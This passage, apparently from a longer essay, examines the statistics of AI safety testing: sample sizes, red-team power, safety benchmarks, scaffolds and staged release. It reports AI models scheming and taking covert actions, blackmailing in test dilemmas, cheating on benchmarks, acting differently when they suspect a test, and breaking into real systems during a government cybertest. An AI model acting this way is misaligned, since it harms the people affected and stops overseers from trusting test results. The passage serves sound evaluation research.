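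In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, lasting six months around the 2024 election. They used five new algorithms to reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Among 9,386 people, the algorithms together reduced affective polarisation by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out had made the groups differ.

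Stray and colleagues present their result as evidence that better algorithms can reduce polarisation, while Meta presented its experiments as evidence that algorithms matter little. Yet the effect Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 SD, is within the range of roughly plus or minus 0.03 SD that the Meta experiments could not rule out. It is also about as large as one year of the national rise in polarisation, if the two scales are comparable. Someone who wants a feed change to transform American politics can fairly call that negligible, but a platform that could make the change for all its users at little cost might think it worthwhile.

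Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, because friends would share different posts and politicians would have less reason to provoke. They also could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. The predictions about friends and politicians are reasonable, but an experiment on 9,386 scattered users cannot test them any better than the Meta experiments could.

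## Whether tests of AI safety measures can detect what they look for

Meta welcomed its null results because they seemed to clear its product, while Head Start's defenders had to explain theirs away. A company that tests AI safety measures can be in either position. If it adds a filter to a model and finds just as many harmful answers with the filter as without it, the result counts against the filter. If it instead tests the finished system and finds no harmful answers, the result is reassuring.

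| | "The measure made no difference" | "The test found no harm" |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Harmful answers with and without the measure | Harmful answers from the finished system |
| Who is tempted to dispute the result | The developer of the measure | The developer's critics |
| What happens if the test is too small | A useful measure looks useless | A dangerous system looks safe |

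If a developer dismisses a disappointing test of its filter as too small, it should expect people to ask whether the tests behind its clean results were also too small. The answer may differ, because the two findings need tests of very different sizes.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials of a system and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Failure rates up to 0.1% are therefore still plausible. In general, with 95% confidence,

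highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials

If a safety measure doesn't fail in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. Statisticians call this calculation, three divided by the number of trials, the rule of three. At 100 million uses a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure.

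The figure of 100,000 assumes that the trials resemble everyday use. Testers often write prompts meant to cause harm, which most users never do. If one use in 10,000 is such an attempt, a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt means at most 10 failures a day. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying, and ten independent attempts raise the chance of getting one to about 1%. The harm also depends on the type of failure, since ten rude replies a day would hardly matter but ten answers that help someone build a weapon could be disastrous.

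In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial way round the problem by estimating the probability that each test query will produce the harmful behaviour, instead of only counting failures. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so researchers can extrapolate to larger numbers. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times the number of queries tested. At that limit, a test of 3,000 queries supports a forecast for about 3 million, which a system handling 100 million queries a day would receive in about 43 minutes.

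### Many answers from one model

The rule of three requires independent trials. If a tester puts one prompt to a model 3,000 times in fresh conversations, the answers may well be independent evidence about how that model handles that prompt. They provide little evidence about other prompts and even less about other models, so for a claim about AI systems in general they are a sample of one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about psychology experiments on language models. Answers from one model version all come from the same network and training, so researchers who treat them like answers from different people greatly exaggerate their sample size.

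Running more copies of the model does not help. Unlike nurses visiting new mothers, who will make different mistakes, copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a request that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

Testing different models adds less evidence when the models make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Repeated answers by one model to the same question had practically uncorrelated errors, but two models' average errors had a correlation of around 0.65 across questions, using methods that limit the influence of extreme questions. At that correlation, 15 models provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones (15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.65)). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models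 and among models from the same developer. Neither paper measured harmful answers, so the figures may not apply to them. Still, clean results from five leading models are probably much weaker evidence than five independent results.

### What red-team tests can show

In a red-team test, people or programs deliberately try to make a model produce something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from such a test:

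1. The sample is large enough to separate a real difference from chance.
2. The test prompts represent the prompts the system will receive in use.
3. Good behaviour on the test prompts carries over to other wordings and other kinds of attack.

For the first condition, Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight widely used sets of test prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safety measure halves that rate, the tests have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. To have an 80% chance, testers would need about 3,700 prompts with the measure and another 3,700 without it. A finding that such a measure made no difference would usually be inconclusive on any of these tests.

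The same tests are much better at showing that harmful answers are not common. The table gives the chance of a clean result for two of the test sizes.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% |

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, that is strong evidence against a harmful-answer rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. A developer can therefore fairly claim both that a test was too small to judge its filter and that it showed fewer than 1% of answers were harmful. The claim fails for rare and catastrophic harms, because a rate of 0.01% could be far too high and the test cannot rule it out.

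These are calculations from assumed harm rates, not measurements of particular models. Of the eight tests, one measures needless refusals and another is a multiple-choice quiz about safety, so neither measures harmful answers. Kaur includes these two because developers cite all eight as evidence that a model is fit for release.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result, meaning a test that finds no harmful answers, then has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 prompts. If "unsafe" means 0.01%, it takes about 92,000. Kaur concludes that if the unsafe rate is below about one harmful answer in 70,000, even 100,000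 clean prompts could not halve the odds. Kaur assumes the ceiling of 100,000. A computer can produce more prompts than that, but it is harder to produce that many that are really different.

Many tests use variations on a few templates, which makes them less precise, just as testing pupils from the same school does. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper limit in the earlier example would then rise from 100,000 failures a day to roughly 340,000.

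On the second condition, Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of similar wording, the test prompts were about three times as close to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the tests do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. On the third condition, Kaur made no new measurements but cited published attacks that succeed by putting a request in the past tense or another language.

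Developers often leave out the figures that readers need to check their claims. Kaur looked at nine safety documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. In that case, Anthropic reported in 2023 that 4 of 328 prompts led its model Claude 2 to give an answer judged more harmful than a refusal. The testers collected five answers to each prompt, but the document does not give the share of answers that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

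Kaur's best suggestion is to make tests more discriminating instead of just larger. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A run of 4,400 clean prompts would reduce the odds by about as much if unsafe models respond unsafely to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. If the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is not evidence either way. Developers can estimate how often a team succeeds against unsafe models by having it attack a positive control, which is a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The method also assumes that the model under test does not recognise the test and change its behaviour.

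### A refusal test with ten prompts

Small tests can also raise false alarms. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on its own answers to mathematics problems, then checked whether it still refused harmful requests. Earlier research had suggested that such training makes models less safe. In a test with ten prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points, which seemed to confirm this, but a change on a single prompt is enough to produce that fall.

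The researchers then wrote a test with 50 prompts, collected four answers to each, and ran it three times on the same stored models. The table shows the percentage-point change in the refusal rate after training.

| What the model trained on | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers (the method in the ten-prompt test) | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Its own most frequent answers | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

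Only the fall of 11.5 points was statistically significant. A team that ran the test only once and happened to get that result could have published it as evidence that the training was dangerous.

Xu and colleagues allowed for the similarity between answers to the same prompt and calculated that the test had 80% power to detect a change of about 11 points. The change in question was about 10 points. They therefore report "a bound rather than a null result", meaning that any change is smaller than about 11 points. That claim is slightly too strong, because the interval for the significant run extends to a fall of almost 20 points.

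Running the same 50 prompts again helps little, because the main limit is the number of prompts. According to the researchers' figures, detecting a 5-point change would take about 240 prompts, and detecting a 2-point change would take about 1,500.

They also show why testers should retest an unchanged model. They gave the untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, on a setting that is supposed to produce the same answer each time. On the second run, it failed nine problems it had solved on the first and solved six others it had missed. Without this check, a developer comparing scores before and after adding a safety measure could easily mistake noise for an effect.

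### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public experiments on whether AI makes people better at harmful tasks. Six found no significant difference, but some of these had only eight or ten people in each group.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

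The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion, which is true only if "substantially" means that completion much more than doubled. They designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, slightly more than a doubling, and the interval includes an increase of that size. So few people finished that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore inconclusive about whether AI doubled novices' success. It is a null result, however, if the threshold is a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern.

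The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. Biology experts and people with good forecasting records had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. That predicted gain of 15 percentage points is well outside the interval around the actual difference, roughly −10 to 7 points. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that the result surprised many experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the result and each other's predictions.

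The secondary results lean towards a benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of them, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. By pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), but they chose this analysis only after completion rates turned out to be low. People who used the models more did no better on the task where AI seemed to help most, and both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

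The trial provides limited reassurance about later models. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. Better models could remove some of the obstacles they recorded, such as wrong technical advice, and people are also becoming more skilled at using AI. In Anthropic's tests, which Vaccaro and colleagues list without sample sizes, people using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as people without AI. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI helped novices substantially with biology problems on a computer. Participants in the laboratory trial may have struggled because they lacked practical skill, which models that are better at answering questions do not necessarily teach. These uncertainties are a reason to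 repeat the trial with current models rather than assume the same result.

### What a convincing null result would need

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes 33 recommendations for trials that compare people with and without access to AI. Several concern null results. Before the trial starts, researchers should name one main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter, and they should consider an equivalence test if they expect little or no effect. They should keep the model version fixed, and they should record how much AI each group actually uses, because people in the comparison group can easily find a chatbot elsewhere. They should also explain in advance how AI is supposed to help and what might stop it from helping, because a null result is hard to interpret otherwise.

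The biology trial followed much of this advice. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and blocked AI tools for the internet group, in which only four people reported using any. But they added new models during the last weeks, which makes it harder to say which models the result describes. The trial's main weakness was its small size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. An outcome that more people achieve, such as progress through the steps, would need fewer participants but would be weaker evidence of whether novices can finish the work.

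The guidelines and Vaccaro and colleagues disagree about which error to guard against. The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 5%, so that early false positives do not mislead the field. The stricter level makes sense when a company claims that its product improves people's work, but in a safety trial it makes danger easier to miss. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only 50% power at the 0.5% level. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and recommend keeping the 5% level and raising power to 95%. The biology trial would then need about 530 people in each group. They also want researchers to claim safety only after an equivalence test, which is the better rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

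A trial of that size could take so long that developers would have replaced the models before the results came out. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past trials to work out how models' scores on standard tests relate to how much they help people, then predicting each new model's effect from its scores. Researchers would run new trials as occasional checks, or when the prediction crossed a danger threshold. So far there are few past trials to use, and most are small. The biology trial is another reason for caution, because its models had been chosen for their high scores on biology tests.

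## Whether behaviour in a test shows how AI systems behave in use

Adding prompts to a test makes rare failures easier to catch but does not make the test more like real use. That depends on the other premises: a fair comparison, proper delivery, the right outcomes at the right time, and a result that still holds for the current system. Some AI researchers borrow openly from older fields. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* builds on Shadish and colleagues' four kinds of validity, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) takes equivalence tests and blinded scoring from clinical trials. Neither paper discusses preschools, migration loans or deworming, so comparisons with those programmes are inferences, not findings by AI researchers.

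### What a safety score measures

A company choosing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may compare candidates on a single safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether the choice of score matters. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks, or standard tests. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

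R-Judge's main score, F1, can reward a model that makes no judgement at all. It combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score were instead the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the program would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

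The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Among the 18 models that completed three of them, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, with 0.89 out of 1, but on R-Judge it classified only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well by failing at the tasks it attempts. If that happened here, a more capable successor that attempted harmful tasks just as often would look much less safe.

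Some of the safety scores reflect general ability much more than others do. On R-Judge, the average success rate on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. After allowing for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between three of the safety benchmarks and success on ordinary tasks. They call this inconclusive because, with so few models, the smallest correlation they could reliably detect was about 0.62. A small sample had already given them a misleading result. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested that one kind of safety came at the expense of the other, but it was 0.02 with 18 models.

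### The software around the model

Developers have one advantage over people who run parenting courses because every copy of a model has had exactly the same training. But companies usually put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up tasks, calls tools or combines answers. Gringras ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 answers.

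Two scaffolds each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant, but in equivalence tests they fell within the 2-point margin Gringras had registered in advance. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1), or about one more bad answer in every 14.

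Some of that fall may come from the format of the benchmark questions. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies received an open question. Gringras found that switching between the two formats moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. A scaffold that passed on the whole question hardly changed scores on open questions (837 of 1,100 answers passed with it, against 843 without it). If a real product loses part of a user's request in the same way, testing the bare model will not reveal that implementation failure.

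The averages also hide large differences between models. On a benchmark of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Averaging the two gives a rise of one point, which would be no use to a company running either model. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to help build the testing software, and asks an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. The overall fall under map-reduce remained when Gringras left Opus out.

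### Training that raises one test score

Anthropic tests its models with fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 to reduce this behaviour.

| Extra training material | Harmful choices in the test |
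|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the harm | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much material | About 1% |
| Good advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice in the last row was very unlike the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised. It also needed 1/28 as much material as the row above.

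The difference between the two methods was clearer in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

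A defender of the test-like training could argue that the dilemmas are the evaluation that matters, since they measure the behaviour that caused the alarm, which fell from 22% to about 1%. A critic would prefer the audits, because few users will ever put a model in those particular dilemmas. The critic is right if the developer claims that the model has become safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known attack. They warn that in other cases such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

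In the last step of preparing the material for the advice method, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, harmful choices fell only from 22% to 19%. A team that skipped it might have concluded that lessons in ethics do not carry over to a model's own actions, mistaking an implementation failure for a theory failure.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audits also cover a limited set of situations, and that other developers might get different results. The outcome may also depend on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical safety training, but the models adopted different values because they had previously learned from different documents about how they should behave. A developer that uses a successful method on its next model therefore has to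 test the method again.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

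A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A model's writing is also a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions.

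If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, then

failure rate in the test = (1 − *s*) × failure rate in use + *s* × failure rate under suspicion

where *s* is the share of test runs in which it is suspicious. Suppose that a suspicious model never fails, and compare two invented safety measures:

| | Suspects a test | Failures in use | Failures in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without measure A | 20% | 10% | 8% |
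| With measure A | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Without measure B | 95% | 10% | 0.5% |
| With measure B | 95% | 2% | 0.1% |

Measure A does not reduce failures in use, but it makes the model more likely to act as if it is being tested, so the test shows failures falling by three quarters. Measure B prevents most failures in use, but few failures occur in the test even without it. Detecting B's effect in the test would take about 2,900 runs with the measure and 2,900 without, compared with about 130 of each if the model behaved as it does in use. A smaller test would probably find no significant difference, and a careless reader would conclude that measure B does not work.

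Models can become more likely to treat a situation as a test even when nobody intends it. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of training meant to improve their abilities. A later version can therefore look safer in tests for reasons unrelated to any safety measure.

This objection applies to one of the best-known successes in the field. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new kind of training cut covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of tests of its o3 model. OpenAI warns that growing awareness of tests may have affected the result. If o3 never misbehaved when suspicious, and the training changed only how often it was suspicious, the formula implies that the share of runs without suspicion would have had to fall by 97%. A rise in suspicion from 20%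 to 60% of runs would only have halved the rate of covert actions, to 6.5%. Greater awareness could therefore account for some of the improvement, but the increase would have to be extreme to account for all of it.

Several findings suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on those tests, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness and decreased when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line telling models that their task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative and based on a couple of days' work.

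A larger comparison found the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the purpose of the test succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen say the match between test and real cases is only approximate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test may still be useful for ranking models, even though it overstates how often they fail in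 real use.

No standard correction for test awareness is possible as long as awareness can change a model's behaviour in either direction. Developers should measure the effect for each test. Adding peralice's extra line is an easy but incomplete way to do this, because a model that has not been told about a test may still infer that it is being tested.

Evaluators also have to decide how to interpret bad behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a British government test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.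 This advice is sound for judging whether a model is capable of harmful conduct, because the targets in July were real. But the OpenAI study is a reason not to assume that bad behaviour is as frequent in use as it is in a test.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of the test.

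### Short-lived models and overlapping safeguards

Sure Start's evaluators had to wait 16 years for exam results, but they were studying the same children throughout. AI models change too quickly for that. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, reviewed Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026, and by November the company had released version 5.2. Harms that build up over years, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for advice, may come from a series of models, and no test of a single version can measure them.

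Developers also use several safeguards at once, so the choice of comparison matters as much as it did for Head Start. Suppose a filter and a model's safety training each stop the same 95 of 100 harmful requests. An evaluator who removes one safeguard at a time will correctly find that neither removal makes any difference, because the remaining safeguard still stops all 95. These results don't show the effect of removing both, which would let 95 more harmful requests through.

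Testing every combination solves this problem. Five safeguards have 32 combinations, which would be far too many for a school trial but may be manageable for a computer. Comparing safeguards is harder among real users. thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Nobody assigned customers to the two versions at random, so a difference in harm could come from the customers rather than the safeguards.

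### Releasing a safety measure in stages

The gradual start of deworming in Busia created a comparison group, and an AI developer could create one on purpose. It could randomly choose half of its customers to get a new filter now, give it to the rest two months later, and compare the two halves in the meantime. It would have to keep everything else the same, unlike Meta, which changed its ordinary feed during the experiments. Assigning whole organisations would be better than assigning individual users, because colleagues share answers. *Principles and Guidelines* similarly recommends matching the unit of assignment to how effects spread.

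Staged release does not automatically provide this kind of evidence. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to cybersecurity firms so that they could repair important software before others got access. That was a sensible precaution, but the firms were very different from later customers, and comparing the two groups would repeat the mistake of the Westinghouse study.

Delaying a safety measure for some people is easiest to justify when the developer does not know whether it helps, or cannot introduce it everywhere at once. Those who wait may also avoid some nuisance. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimates that Fable 5's safeguards interrupt about 5% of ordinary queries. The delay is much harder to justify when the likely victims are outsiders who never agreed to take part.

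The number of incidents also limits what this comparison can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a filter halves some kind of harm, a developer needs about 47 incidents in the group that waits. If one account in 100,000 has an incident each month, and each group has a million accounts, the waiting group would take nearly five months to produce that many. That delay may be acceptable for rude or misleading answers, but it would be indefensible for help with a weapon, where the developer should protect everyone and look for evidence elsewhere. A short delay also cannot reveal slow harms, because the comparison ends when the waiting group gets the filter.

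### Incident records

Records of past failures can be collected without withholding protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling, and less on tests before release. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a new framework under which OpenAI publishes such incidents, starting with six.

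A list of incidents shows what can happen but not how often. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, a Russian news report, includes OpenAI's caveat that its cases come from different models and conditions, so nobody can calculate an overall rate from them. A rate can be estimated for the July attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 35%). AISI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the figure does not apply to a product that has them.

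A large number of records can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A rate of four in 481 million is misleadingly low, because the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible signs of internet access, and a model without access cannot break into outside systems. Claude also reviewed the flagged transcripts, and it may share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

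Records can also give a false picture of safety measures. If reports of harm fall after a developer adds a filter, the reason may be that there is less harm, that the users have changed, or that the monitor misses more. OpenAI points out that safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from learning what the model would have done next.

### Replaying the same conversation

A developer can give the same conversation to a model with and without a safety measure and compare the results, whereas an evaluator of a preschool cannot observe the same child both with and without the programme. To test a filter that blocks finished answers, researchers can run it on stored answers and count how many it stops. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, another model imitates the tools'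 responses. Tests based on real conversations are more like real use than tests based on invented prompts, although inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal that the model is being tested.

Replaying a stored conversation with a new version of an AI system is exact only until the new version's answer differs from the old one's. If the new version refuses a request that the old one answered, the stored conversation contains the user's reaction to the answer, not to the refusal. A real user might give up, explain a harmless purpose or look for the information elsewhere, and these have very different consequences. To find out which is most common, a developer needs a trial with real users, which brings delays and ethical limits.
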